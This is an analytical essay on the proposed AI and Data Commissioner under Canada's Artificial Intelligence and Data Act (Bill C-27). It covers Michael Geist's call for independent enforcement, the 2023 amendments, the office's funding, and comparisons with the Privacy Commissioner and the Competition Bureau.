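# Michael Geist on the independence of Canada's proposed AI and Data Commissioner

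## How AIDA placed the commissioner inside the industry department

Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who specialises in internet and technology law, called for independent enforcement of Canada's proposed law on artificial intelligence. He doubted that the office the government had planned for this role, an AI and Data Commissioner, could be a true enforcement agency.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed general law on commercial AI. It was the third part of Bill C-27, which François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. The other two parts would have rewritten the privacy rules for private companies and created a tribunal for privacy cases. Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), drafted AIDA and would have administered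 it. ISED also has the task of helping Canadian industry grow, including the AI industry.

AIDA came as a surprise. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, notes that the government had held no public consultation on it. The prime minister's instructions to Champagne six months earlier had mentioned AI only in connection with technical standards and support for innovation and research. But the prime minister had already asked the previous industry minister in 2019 for a "Data Commissioner" to oversee new rules for large digital companies, and the 2021 federal budget set aside money for the post.

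The House sent Bill C-27 to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) in April 2023. Champagne appeared there on 26 September, as the committee began its study, and outlined amendments without supplying their wording. Two days later the committee voted to demand the drafts, and it received the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November. The bill was still in committee when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session and all unfinished government bills. The law firm Gowling WLG gives the date as 6 January 2025 in its history of Canadian privacy reform.

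### The powers in the 2022 bill

The commissioner appears in section 33 of AIDA, which is two sentences long in the original bill. The minister "may designate a senior official" of the minister's own department as commissioner, "whose role is to assist the Minister" in administering and enforcing the main part of the Act, and may delegate powers to that official. Both steps were optional, so a minister could have run AIDA without a commissioner, or with one who held the title but no powers.

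These provisions do not mention ISED. Section 31 would have let cabinet put any minister in charge of AIDA, with the Minister of Industry as the default, and the commissioner would have been an official in that minister's department. Cabinet could have moved responsibility for AIDA out of the industry department by order, but the commissioner would still have worked for a minister.

Nearly every enforcement power in the original bill belonged to the minister. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes these powers. The minister could order a company to hand over its records. The minister could also order a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense in both cases, if there were reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the Act. After an audit, the minister could order the company to address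 anything in the audit report. The minister could order a company to stop using a "high-impact" system, the category that AIDA regulated most closely, if the system created a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also file these orders in the Federal Court, which made them enforceable as orders of that court.

The minister could delegate all of this to the commissioner except the power to make regulations. That exception mattered a great deal because the drafters had left so much of AIDA to regulations. Cabinet would decide which systems counted as high-impact, what companies had to do to assess and reduce risks, and what qualifications an auditor needed. The minister would make a smaller set of rules on matters such as record-keeping and the publication of information.

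AIDA provided for administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without going to court, but section 29 left the entire scheme to cabinet, including the amounts, the procedure, the appeals and the choice of who would impose the penalties. Cabinet could have allowed the minister to pick those people. AIDA also created criminal offences for more serious cases, in which a court would set the fine after a prosecution. A company that broke its main duties under the Act risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater.

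AIDA gave the commissioner no fixed term of office, no protection from removal, no separate budget and no duty to report to Parliament. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is an agent of Parliament and reports to it. Scassa concluded that the AI and Data Commissioner would have no independence and no security of tenure. Federal civil servants have some protection against dismissal, but it covers their job in the department, not the title of commissioner.

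The second part of the same bill included such safeguards for members of the new privacy tribunal, who would serve terms of up to five years and whom cabinet could remove only for cause. The difference has a reasonable basis, since a tribunal decides disputes between a regulator and a company and has to be neutral between them. But an official who chooses which companies to investigate is also open to pressure, and AIDA offered that official no comparable protection.

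### A hiring system under suspicion

To see where the minister would have made decisions, suppose that a Toronto company sells employers in several provinces software that ranks job applicants. A newspaper reports that the software ranks women below men with the same experience. If the company has no justification for the difference, the ranking would have been "biased output" under AIDA, a term the drafters tied to the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act.

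Under the 2022 bill, the software is a high-impact system if it meets criteria that cabinet has yet to write. If the criteria leave out hiring software, most of the Act does not apply to the company. If they include it, the company must take measures against bias, check that the measures work and keep records of both.

A woman the software ranked low can write to the minister but cannot open a formal case, because AIDA had no complaints procedure. The minister decides whether the newspaper's findings are reasonable grounds to believe the system could produce biased output. If they are, the minister may order the company to hand over its detailed records, but does not have to.

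If the minister asks for the records and they show that the company tested for bias once, found some and changed nothing, the minister can order an audit. The minister must choose whether an independent auditor or the company itself conducts it, and that choice could easily determine what the audit finds. The report goes to the minister, who decides whether to order a correction and which one.

Stopping the software altogether would be harder. The minister would need to find a serious risk of imminent harm. AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological injury, damage to property or economic loss, and treated biased output as a separate concept. The minister would have to conclude that a woman who loses a job because of a faulty ranking suffers an economic loss, which is plausible, and that the risk of that loss is serious and imminent. A minister who preferred not to act could reasonably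 read the law differently.

The minister may publicize the company's contravention if the minister thinks it is in the public interest to do so. A monetary penalty depends on the scheme cabinet has set up, and a fine depends on a successful prosecution.

The commissioner could have taken any of the minister's decisions in this example, but only as the minister's delegate. If ISED had also given the company a grant and its minister had praised it as a Canadian success, nothing in AIDA would have required the minister to step aside or to explain a decision to do nothing. Lawyers and policy writers say that a minister who both promotes and regulates an industry has a dual role. The example shows that a minister would have had many chances to protect the company without breaking any rule, though it does not show that a minister would have used them.

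### The amendments of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the government had accepted that the arrangement needed to change. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged in the guide to its amendments that many stakeholders thought the minister had too many powers and the commissioner had no clear role. Some also saw a conflict of interest between enforcement and the department's economic priorities. At a committee hearing, an MP raised the same worry about a commissioner who "reports directly to the minister" (transcript, openparliament.ca).

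Champagne responded by giving the commissioner some powers directly instead of by delegation. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023) merged the new wording into the old in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*. Compared with the original bill, the main decisions are assigned as follows.

| Decision | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the commissioner | Minister | Minister |
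| Ordering a company to hand over documents | Minister | Commissioner |
| Auditing a company, or ordering an audit | Minister (by order only) | Commissioner |
| Sharing information with other regulators | Minister | Commissioner |
| Ordering a company to correct a contravention | Minister | Minister |
| Ordering a company to stop a system | Minister | Minister |
| Publishing a contravention | Minister | Minister |
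| Designing the monetary penalties | Cabinet | Cabinet |

The new audit power was much stronger than the old one. The commissioner could enter business premises, copy data and test an AI system, and could do some of this remotely. In another committee transcript on openparliament.ca, one witness called the remote access power unprecedented in liberal democracies and supported having the commissioner report to Parliament instead of the minister.

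One of the amendments did protect the commissioner's judgment. Under a new section 15.1, the minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a contravention, and had to give the minister written reasons. So a minister could not use the office to harass a company. The section did not address a minister who wanted a company left alone. Although the amendments gave the minister no express power to forbid an audit, the commissioner would have known that the minister had made the appointment and could make the next one.

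*Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin on the amendments by the law firm Fasken, states that only the minister would keep the power to issue orders. That is a little too broad, since the commissioner could order documents and audits. The minister kept the power to order changes to what a company does with its product.

The invented hiring case would at first have gone differently under Champagne's amendments. They included a list of high-impact uses, with recruitment and hiring at the top, so the case would no longer have had to wait for cabinet to write the criteria (although cabinet could still change the list). After reading the newspaper report, the commissioner could have asked for the company's assessment of its own system, gone in and tested the software. But once the audit had confirmed the bias, the minister would have decided what the company had to do about it. The amendments widened the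 minister's choices by allowing the minister to order a system off the market if the company could not be brought into compliance. That power would have covered a biased hiring tool without any argument about economic loss.

Some of the smaller changes had mixed effects on the commissioner's independence. One motion deleted two lines of section 33, probably the ones that described the commissioner's role as assisting the minister. Another required the commissioner to publish an annual enforcement report on a website, but not to table it in Parliament. A third gave the minister the commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant. A minister who found the commissioner inconvenient could therefore have left the post empty and taken back all of its powers, including the audit power.

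ISED acknowledged in its guide that the commissioner "would still sit within ISED" and described the aim as letting the commissioner carry out key functions independently. It had promised in an earlier companion document a centre of expertise "structurally separated" from the department's other activities. None of the motions wrote that separation into the law, so it would have depended on the department's internal organisation, which a later minister could change.

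Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer who had testified before the INDU committee, concluded that the amendments did nothing to make the commissioner independent of ISED. This was one of his several objections to what he saw as AIDA's central flaw, the concentration of authority over AI in a single department. He thought ISED lacked the knowledge to regulate so many kinds of AI. He also objected that it was taking over the regulation of discrimination from the Canadian Human Rights Commission, and that it could take over the regulation of banking or medical devices from the agencies that already understood them.

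The amendments gave the commissioner statutory audit powers and a duty to refuse baseless requests. These are real gains over a role that existed only by delegation, so "nothing" is too strong a description of the commissioner's powers. It is accurate for the commissioner's position, because the minister would still have chosen the commissioner from the department's own staff, with no fixed term and no protection from removal, and the department would still have controlled the money. Others read the amendments the same way. In a later brief, the advocacy group OpenMedia still listed the lack of an independent commissioner among the concerns of the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations nationally.

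Sookman wanted a "hub and spoke" model rather than an independent AI commissioner. Existing regulators, such as Health Canada and the financial supervisor, would each receive the expertise to deal with AI in their own fields. Giving the commissioner a fixed term and a separate budget would have addressed one of his objections, but not his larger one about centralisation.

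## Geist's case for independent enforcement

In April 2023 Geist urged the government to scrap AIDA. He was replying to an open letter from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, in which some of Canada's leading AI experts asked politicians to move the bill forward before the summer. Geist agreed that Canada needed rules for AI, but he objected that the bill left nearly everything to regulations that would take years to write. He counted at most 43 sitting days before the summer break, which he considered too few to study a privacy law, a tribunal and an AI law together. He wanted the government to put privacy reform first and to hold a proper public consultation on AI, with topics including "how to develop effective administration and oversight".

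Geist wrote nothing more about enforcement in the post, and he did not mention the commissioner or the minister's dual role. He evidently thought the government had not settled how to oversee AI, but he did not yet propose a remedy.

He came closer on 26 October 2023, when he testified before the INDU committee. Each witness had five minutes to address all of Bill C-27, and Geist spent most of his on privacy. He questioned the minister's wish to be first with an AI law and complained that the government had not yet published the text of its overhaul of the AI bill, but he spent only one sentence on the bill's content. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), he said that the AI bill and the proposed changes raised "a host of concerns, including the need for independent enforcement". His other example was the government's plan to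 treat search and social media algorithms as high-impact systems. An MP later asked him about the algorithms, but nobody asked what he meant by independent enforcement, and he did not say who should appoint the commissioner or control the office's budget. He also could not have been judging the commissioner's new audit powers, because he did not have the text of the amendments.

Geist's comments on privacy elsewhere in his testimony suggest what he thinks makes enforcement work. He said that businesses have the money and expertise to fight complaints, while most Canadians do not. Under the existing law, the Privacy Commissioner could only issue non-binding findings, and companies weighed the risk of ignoring them. He recalled that Bell, the telecommunications company, had at first rejected some. Findings, he added, sometimes took 12 to 18 months because the office lacked resources. The Privacy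 Commissioner was already independent of ministers, so independence had not been enough. An independent AI commissioner with weak powers and too few staff could have had the same problems.

Geist's direct statements on the AI commissioner's office are brief: a clause in 2023 and one paragraph of a blog post in April 2024. The paragraph discusses the office's resources and followed the government's announcement of new spending on AI. Geist also discussed AIDA on his podcast, Law Bytes, with Florian Martin-Bariteau, Bianca Wylie and Andrew Clement, but the episode descriptions cover the bill's missing detail, the process behind it and the campaign to split it in two, not the commissioner. Clement raised ISED's conflict of interest in his own testimony to the committee, as the University of Toronto Faculty of Information reported.

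### The $5.1 million office

The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced the $2.4 billion package on 7 April, nine days before the budget. The smallest item was $5.1 million for the Office of the AI and Data Commissioner, which Geist found perhaps the most troubling. In *AI Spending is Not an AI Strategy*, he pointed out that the office did not exist and would not exist unless Bill C-27 passed. He also called $5.1 million "not a serious number for creating a true enforcement agency", noting that the Privacy Commissioner's office estimated that it alone needed another $25 million.

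The office's share of the package is about 0.2%, but the announcement did not give the number of years each sum would cover. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2024* (2024) gave those periods about a week after Geist wrote, and they change the comparison. The last column below spreads each sum evenly over its period.

| Purpose | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | $2 billion | Five years from 2024-25 | $400 million |
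| AI startups and adoption in key sectors | $200 million | Five years from 2024-25 | $40 million |
| Adoption by small and medium-sized businesses | $100 million | Five years from 2024-25 | $20 million |
| Skills training | $50 million | Four years from 2025-26 | $12.5 million |
| AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Five years from 2024-25 | $10 million |
| AI and Data Commissioner's office | $5.1 million | 2025-26 only | $5.1 million |

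On these averages, the office would have received about 1% of the package's spending in 2025-26, which is five times the share calculated from the totals but still very little. The three programs for computing, startups and adoption would have received roughly $90 for every dollar that went to the commissioner.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Financial Information* (2023) describes the $25 million as permanent annual funding, on top of a budget of $29.5 million that paid for 207 staff. It would have covered the office's new duties under Bill C-27 and made up for existing underfunding, and the government had so far allocated less than half of it. Geist was therefore comparing one year's money for a new office with a permanent increase for an old one. Still, if the AI commissioner's staff had cost as much per person as the Privacy Commissioner's, $5.1 million would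 have paid for about 36 people to oversee high-impact AI systems across the private sector.

But the office would have spent 2025-26 setting up. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and strategic management at the University of Toronto, noted in her *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023) that the government expected to spend two years on regulations after AIDA became law. Geist thought the bill might pass in 2025. The commissioner would have had few detailed rules to enforce that year, even though the budget described the money as letting the office "begin enforcing" the Act. The Privacy Commissioner's temporary funding to prepare for Bill C-27 was $15 million over five years, with no more than $4 million in any one year. But that office already had 207 people, while the AI commissioner would have had to hire and train a new team.

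Geist was right that $5.1 million could not sustain a serious regulator, though it might have covered a year of hiring. More worryingly, the budget promised five years of money for computing but only one for enforcement, so a company deciding how much to spend on compliance could not have known how large the regulator would be.

### Geist's fear of deterring investment

Geist's last point about the $5.1 million concerned the objectives of a government that was offering AI companies billions of dollars while preparing a law that large technology companies called vague and costly. He asked whether the spending or the cost of regulation would matter more to those companies. He compared Canada with France and Germany, which had tried to weaken the European Union's AI rules once they saw a threat to their AI industries.

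This is close to the dual-role argument, but Geist was describing a choice that the whole government had to make. He did not write that the industry minister would go easy on companies the minister was trying to promote. Some of the money would not have gone through ISED itself. Regional development agencies would have handled the $200 million for startups and adoption, and the National Research Council would have handled the $100 million for smaller businesses.

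Geist also worried about too much regulation. He ended the post by complaining of "mixed signals", among them legislation that might discourage private investment. Six months earlier, he had told the INDU committee to ignore the "scare tactics" of businesses that said privacy rules would harm innovation, because they had said so since the 1990s and had adapted each time. He did not explain why AI might be different. One possible reason is that companies had lived with privacy law for two decades, while AIDA left most of their duties to regulations not yet written. Companies can adapt more easily to a strict rule than to an unknown one. Geist wanted clearer legislation and an independent body with enough money to enforce it, rather than the toughest possible regulator.

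### The dual-role argument

Other critics said much more about why the commissioner should be independent. Brenda McPhail, a privacy expert who testified alongside Geist, recommended independent oversight of AIDA, as did *Planned Obsolescence*, a report by CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at Geist's university. Four days after Geist's testimony, The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reported the complaint that the commissioner would answer to a minister whose office had a mandate to promote AI. "It's not independent," the policy researcher Christelle Tessono told the publication.

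Sam Andrey, managing director of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the INDU committee that the minister would have "competing roles", championing the economic benefits of AI while policing its risks (testimony on openparliament.ca). He wanted the commissioner to be independent of the minister and the office to have "sufficient resources". Geist raised these two concerns separately. On another occasion, Andrey called the choice of a departmental official "unacceptable". Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, objected that the promoter of AI would also be its regulator, with wide ministerial discretion. The fullest version of this argument is in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025), which was published after AIDA had died.

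None of them set the argument out step by step. Reconstructed from what they said, it runs as follows:

1. The industry minister has a duty to help Canadian AI companies grow.
2. The same minister would control the enforcement of AIDA, either directly or through a commissioner who depends on the minister.
3. Enforcing AIDA would sometimes hurt a company or technology that the minister is trying to promote.
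4. A minister in that position would tend to put promotion first.
5. Therefore AIDA's enforcement would be too weak in those cases, and someone independent of the minister should be in charge of it.

The minister has a duty to promote the industry. Brandusescu and Sieber quote ISED's mandate to make Canadian industry "more productive and competitive in the global economy". ISED also invested in particular companies. In April 2024 the Prime Minister named Sanctuary AI, a Vancouver robotics company, as one the government had supported through its Strategic Innovation Fund, which ISED runs. If Sanctuary AI had sold a system that AIDA covered, the minister responsible for the investment would also have been responsible for enforcing the Act against the company.

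The 2022 bill, the version Brandusescu and Sieber describe, gave the minister nearly complete control over enforcement. The 2023 amendments reduced that control, mainly for audits.

ISED could have replied that regulation and promotion support each other. The preamble to Bill C-27 treated public trust as the key to growth in the digital economy, and customers may well be more willing to buy AI products if they know someone is checking them. This gives a minister who cares about growth a good reason to want some enforcement, but a much weaker reason to support a particular order. The whole industry shares the benefit of greater trust, while an order to withdraw a product mainly harms one company, which can object directly to the minister's office.

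Most of the disagreement is about whether the minister would give in. Brandusescu and Sieber think that departments that both promote and regulate an industry "inevitably favour promotion", and their main evidence is nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs until Congress voted in 1974 to break it up and give regulation to a separate agency. Brandusescu and Sieber also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's advice that those who assess nuclear safety should be independent. This history is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but "inevitably" goes too far. They give no example of a Canadian industry minister who dropped a case to protect a company. Geist's example of France and Germany does show governments putting domestic industry ahead of AI rules, but they did so while the rules were still under negotiation, when an independent commissioner could not have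 stopped them.

Brandusescu and Sieber also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves it. The dual role makes capture easier because the minister already wants the industry to do well. Making the commissioner independent of the minister would have removed that route to capture, but companies can also capture an independent agency, for example by supplying most of its technical expertise or hiring its staff.

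AIDA never took effect and Parliament never created the office, so the critics' prediction of weak enforcement went untested. The bill died before the start of the fiscal year for which the government had budgeted the $5.1 million. A proper test would have needed several years of decisions. Researchers could then have checked, for instance, whether companies with ISED funding received fewer audits and milder orders than similar companies without it.

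A more cautious version of the argument is easier to defend because it rests only on the minister's conflicting duties and the lack of any obligation to give reasons, not on a prediction of how ministers behave. Suppose that the minister in the invented hiring case reviews the audit honestly and decides that the company need not change its software. Neither the woman whom the software ranked low nor the company's competitors can tell whether this was a favour to a company that the minister has funded and praised. AIDA would not have required the minister to explain the decision, so even a scrupulous minister would have had trouble earning their confidence. Balsillie came close to this point when he asked for agencies that Parliament could call in to explain their reasoning.

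### Hadfield's defence of a ministerial appointee

Hadfield sent her brief to the committee eleven days after Geist testified. She wanted Parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible, with changes, and the commissioner to remain a ministerial appointee. She argued that although AI regulation looks technical, many enforcement decisions balance economic, social and political interests, and an elected government should have a say in them. She added that AI changes quickly and that a commissioner close to the government could coordinate with it more easily.

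Her other reason was that an independent commissioner with a mandate to protect the public would focus on harm and neglect the benefits of AI. This is plausible, because people blame the regulator when a dangerous product reaches the market, but few notice when a nervous regulator keeps a useful one off it. However, Hadfield's prediction is as untested as the critics' prediction about ministers, for the same reason.

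The best reply to her democratic argument is that elected politicians can decide what the law requires while an independent official decides whether a particular company has complied. AIDA already left most of the big trade-offs to cabinet, which would have written the regulations. In the hiring example, cabinet would decide whether hiring software counts as high-impact and how companies must test it for bias, and voters could hold cabinet responsible for those choices. The commissioner would decide whether one Toronto company had done the tests, which doesn't depend on the company's importance to Canada's AI industry. If the commissioner were too strict across the board, cabinet could change the regulations for everyone.

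Hadfield's brief partly supports this reply. She proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, who compete to sell their services to AI companies. She wrote that the key element is a division between setting policy and implementing it. If private firms can apply a policy that elected politicians have set, an independent public official should be able to do so too. Under her plan, however, the government would keep control because it would test the private regulators and could revoke their licences, whereas a minister could not dismiss an independent commissioner over an unwelcome decision.

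Rules and individual cases are also harder to separate than the reply implies. An order to shut down the hiring software would disrupt every employer that uses it, including those that have done nothing wrong, and someone has to decide whether stopping the bias justifies that disruption. A commissioner with 36 staff would have to choose which industries to investigate first, which is a policy decision. And where the regulations are vague, whoever applies them ends up making the rules. Hadfield's objection would therefore have been strongest in AIDA's first years, before cabinet had filled in the details, and would have become much weaker as the regulations grew more specific.

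Hadfield also proposed a compromise: if Parliament insisted on an independent commissioner, it should make the commissioner responsible for promoting AI innovation and use as well as for reducing harm. This would remove the minister's influence over cases, but it would give the commissioner the same two jobs that the critics did not trust the minister to combine. Parliament could have met her concern more simply by requiring the commissioner to consider how much an order would hinder innovation before issuing it, without making the commissioner responsible for the industry's growth.

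## The commissioner compared with independent regulators

Hadfield and the critics disagreed about whether the commissioner should depend on the minister, but dependence is a matter of degree. A regulator's security against the government can also vary separately from its power. Its security depends on who appoints its head and for how long, who can remove that person, who controls the budget and who receives the reports. Its power depends on whether it can open cases and issue orders itself, and whether the courts will let its decisions stand.

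AIDA's critics usually compared the proposed AI commissioner with the Privacy Commissioner. CIPPIC noted that the AI commissioner would "assist" a minister while the Privacy Commissioner reports directly to Parliament, and it saw no reason for the difference. It cited guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that a regulator should be at arm's length from government and should not have competing goals. Geist compared the two offices' funding, not their legal status. He did not compare the AI commissioner with the Commissioner of Competition, who heads the Competition Bureau, the federal agency that enforces competition law.

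The Bureau is a useful test because it is part of ISED, the industry department, so Champagne was responsible for it too. If being part of that department made serious enforcement impossible, the Bureau could not do its job either.

### Three commissioners in law

Under the Government of Canada's *Privacy Act* (1985), cabinet appoints the Privacy Commissioner after consulting the leaders of the recognised parties, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the choice. Under the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985), cabinet appoints the Commissioner of Competition without needing Parliament's approval, and also sets the salary. The table compares both posts with the AI commissioner's post as it would have been under Champagne's amendments of November 2023. It describes the Privacy Commissioner's powers over private companies under existing law, not those in Bill C-27.

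| | AI and Data Commissioner | Privacy Commissioner | Commissioner of Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Minister picks a departmental official | Cabinet, with the approval of both Houses | Cabinet |
| Term | None | Seven years | Cabinet decides |
| Removal | No protection | Only for cause, at the request of both Houses | No protection in the Act |
| Budget | Part of ISED's | Separate from any department's | Part of ISED's |
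| Reports | Published on a website | Go to Parliament | Go to the minister, who tables them in Parliament |
| Opening a case | Commissioner, on reasonable grounds | Commissioner, after a complaint or on reasonable grounds | Commissioner; the minister or six residents can also require an inquiry |
| Ordering a company to change its conduct | Minister | Federal Court | Competition Tribunal or a court |
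| Role of the courts | Judicial review | Federal Court hears the matter afresh | Appeal from the Tribunal |

The Privacy Commissioner has by far the most secure post. A government that disliked an investigation could dismiss the Commissioner only for cause and with a public vote in both Houses. The Commissioner of Competition is barely safer than the AI commissioner would have been. Under Canada's Interpretation Act, the government can dismiss an appointee at will unless the law that creates the post provides otherwise, and the Competition Act does not. In 2023, the government kept Matthew Boswell on as Commissioner of Competition for two more years (Government of Canada, 2023). A commissioner who wants another short term has some reason to keep the government happy.

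None of the three commissioners can personally order a company to change its conduct. The Privacy Commissioner has to go to the Federal Court, and the Commissioner of Competition usually has to persuade the Competition Tribunal, whose members are Federal Court judges and lay experts. Under AIDA, the commissioner would have had to persuade the minister. Separating the investigator from the decision-maker is normal and often fair to the company, but AIDA was unusual in making the decision-maker a politician with a duty to promote the industry.

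The Bureau's example therefore suggests that an agency inside ISED can enforce the law if someone outside the department decides its cases. The Competition Act also makes the Commissioner of Competition, not the minister, responsible for enforcing it. Champagne's amendments went partway towards this. In the merged text by Austin and colleagues, a new subsection required the AI commissioner to "administer and enforce" the main part of AIDA, taking into account the size and nature of each business. But the minister would have kept the power to make orders and would still have chosen the analysts who helped to enforce the Act. The commissioner could have delegated audits only to employees of the minister's department.

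AIDA would, in one respect, have protected its commissioner better than the Competition Act does. The Minister of Industry can direct the Commissioner of Competition to open an inquiry, whereas the amended AIDA would have required its commissioner to refuse baseless requests.

The contrast was sharper within Bill C-27 itself, whose first part would have let the Privacy Commissioner order a company to stop breaking the new privacy law, as the Library of Parliament explains. If the Toronto company in the invented hiring case had also collected applicants' photographs without the required consent, an applicant could have complained to the Privacy Commissioner, who could have investigated and ordered the company to stop. If the commissioner had dropped the complaint, the applicant would have received reasons. For the biased ranking, AIDA gave the same applicant no right to complain or to receive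 reasons, and left any order to the minister. The government was evidently willing to give an independent official binding powers over companies, but chose not to do so for AI.

### Geist's exchange with Masse on the privacy tribunal

Under Bill C-27, however, a company could have appealed the Privacy Commissioner's findings and orders to a new privacy tribunal, and only the tribunal could have imposed penalties. Brian Masse, a New Democratic MP, asked Geist about this plan at the hearing in October 2023. He was worried that the Competition Tribunal had recently dismissed the Competition Bureau's case to block Rogers from buying Shaw, a smaller telecommunications rival.

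Geist told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he understood why the Rogers case made people sceptical of tribunals. But he saw a problem with the existing system, in which a Federal Court judge hears a privacy case de novo, starting from scratch instead of asking whether the commissioner's conclusion was reasonable. Geist thought this almost encouraged companies to fight difficult cases, because they got a second chance. A tribunal might help if the courts regarded it as expert and showed its decisions some deference. In his opening remarks he had said that what matters is how soon a complainant gets "a binding final outcome", not how soon the commissioner finishes.

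Geist supported the tribunal on the condition that it had real expertise and members who represented the public interest. He noted that an earlier version of the bill had required only one privacy expert, while the new one, Bill C-27, required about half the members to be experts. The bill called for three to six members, at least three of them with experience in information and privacy law. When Masse suggested that the tribunal would work if industry respected it, Geist replied, "I don't really care if business respects the tribunal," and said he cared whether the courts did.

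Scassa, another witness, disagreed with Geist. She said the Federal Court starts afresh because the existing privacy law tells it to, and Parliament could change that rule without creating a tribunal. She also pointed out that companies don't appeal to the court, because the commissioner's findings bind nobody and there is nothing to appeal. Under the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), a complainant can ask the court for a hearing after receiving the commissioner's report. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA* adds that the office can sometimes do so too. A company that rejects a finding can therefore wait for someone to take it to court.

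This changes Geist's explanation more than his conclusion. Whether the company or the commissioner goes to court, the commissioner has to prove the case again. Geist's example was the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of Facebook users. The Privacy Commissioner published findings against Facebook in April 2019 and lost in the Federal Court four years later. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled in the commissioner's favour only in September 2024, almost a year after Geist described the case as still before the courts.

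Scassa also objected that government appointees would review an independent regulator. Cabinet would have chosen the tribunal's members on the recommendation of a minister, by default the Minister of Industry. The members could have overturned even the commissioner's non-binding interpretations of the law. She gave the example of joint investigations with the privacy commissioners of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec. If all four commissioners agreed on a finding, the tribunal could have rejected the federal commissioner's part of it and left the provincial commissioners on their own.

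Scassa is more persuasive than Geist on deference. In its 2019 *Vavilov* decision, the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should normally ask only whether an administrative decision was reasonable, and that a tribunal's expertise no longer determines which standard they apply. The route to court that Parliament provides matters more. Bill C-27 made the tribunal's decisions final except for judicial review, so the tribunal would probably have received the deference Geist wanted. But Parliament could have used the same wording for the Privacy Commissioner's orders. Scassa pointed out that the provincial commissioners already make orders subject only to judicial review.

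A better reason to want a tribunal is fairness. A commissioner who investigates a company, finds it guilty and fines it $10 million has acted as police officer, prosecutor and judge. Separate adjudicators can give the company a fairer hearing, which may be worth some delay. Geist expected heavier penalties to make companies fight harder, and a company with a real complaint about fairness would have a stronger case in court. Scassa's worry about who appoints the adjudicators remains, although the bill promised them fixed terms and dismissal only for cause.

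Geist and Masse were discussing privacy, and neither applied the argument to AIDA. But it shows that a secure post alone cannot make a regulator's decisions final or effective. In the hiring case, a commissioner with the Privacy Commissioner's existing powers could only have asked the company to fix its software. A determined minister could have forced the company to fix it, but AIDA's weakness was that nobody could make an unwilling minister act.

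### Designs that others proposed for AIDA

Several other people described the kind of institution that Geist had left undefined, and they disagreed about what AIDA was missing.

*AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, a 2022 report by Tessono, Stevens and colleagues at three universities, proposed the most complete separation from government. It would have made the AI commissioner an agent of Parliament and created an independent tribunal to impose penalties, set out good practice for audits and enforce the law. The industry minister would have lost control of both the investigator and the decision, and cabinet could no longer have chosen who imposed penalties. But if a minister recommended the tribunal's members, political influence could return at the last stage, a problem Scassa saw in the privacy bill. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Yuka Sai predicted that businesses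 would use the privacy tribunal to prolong disputes and that industry would soon capture it. An AI tribunal with weak safeguards could have had the same problems.

The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) followed a discussion with more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry. Christelle Tessono and Sam Andrey, who had helped write the earlier report, took part, so the two proposals are not entirely separate. The Dais preferred a commissioner approved by Parliament but would have accepted a cabinet appointment. This fallback gives up a lot because, as the Dais itself explains, cabinet appointments begin with a recommendation from the responsible minister. It lists the Commissioner of Competition as an example. Without a fixed term and protection from dismissal, a cabinet appointee would have been only slightly more secure than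 the official AIDA proposed.

The Dais's proposals did more to improve how cases would start. It wanted to let the public complain to the commissioner and let the commissioner audit companies before anyone suspected a violation. The woman in the hiring case could then have filed a complaint, or the commissioner could have tested the software before a newspaper looked into it. The submission did not settle which orders the commissioner could issue or how courts would review them.

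Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, addressed part of that gap when she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the amended commissioner was still too closely tied to ISED. She suggested a fully separate office that could impose monetary penalties or require a company to correct its accountability framework, the written policies that AIDA would have required for managing an AI system. The commissioner could then have punished violations without the minister's help. Régis did not mention a power to order the hiring software off the market.

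Jennifer Quaid, a competition law specialist, was more concerned with what the regulator could do than with how its head was appointed. In testimony on openparliament.ca, she said a commissioner could not do the work alone and suggested an agency "not unlike the Competition Bureau". She admired the Bureau's specialised staff and its combination of criminal, civil and administrative enforcement with public education and policy work. She also wanted companies to report to the regulator regularly instead of waiting for it to ask. Such an agency would be much better at judging whether a company's bias tests were sound. Quaid also called for independence, but copying the Bureau would not provide it, because the Bureau's head has no protected term and its funding comes through ISED. She acknowledged the model was imperfect. The most valuable feature for AIDA to copy would have been the Bureau's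 use of an outside tribunal, which worried Masse.

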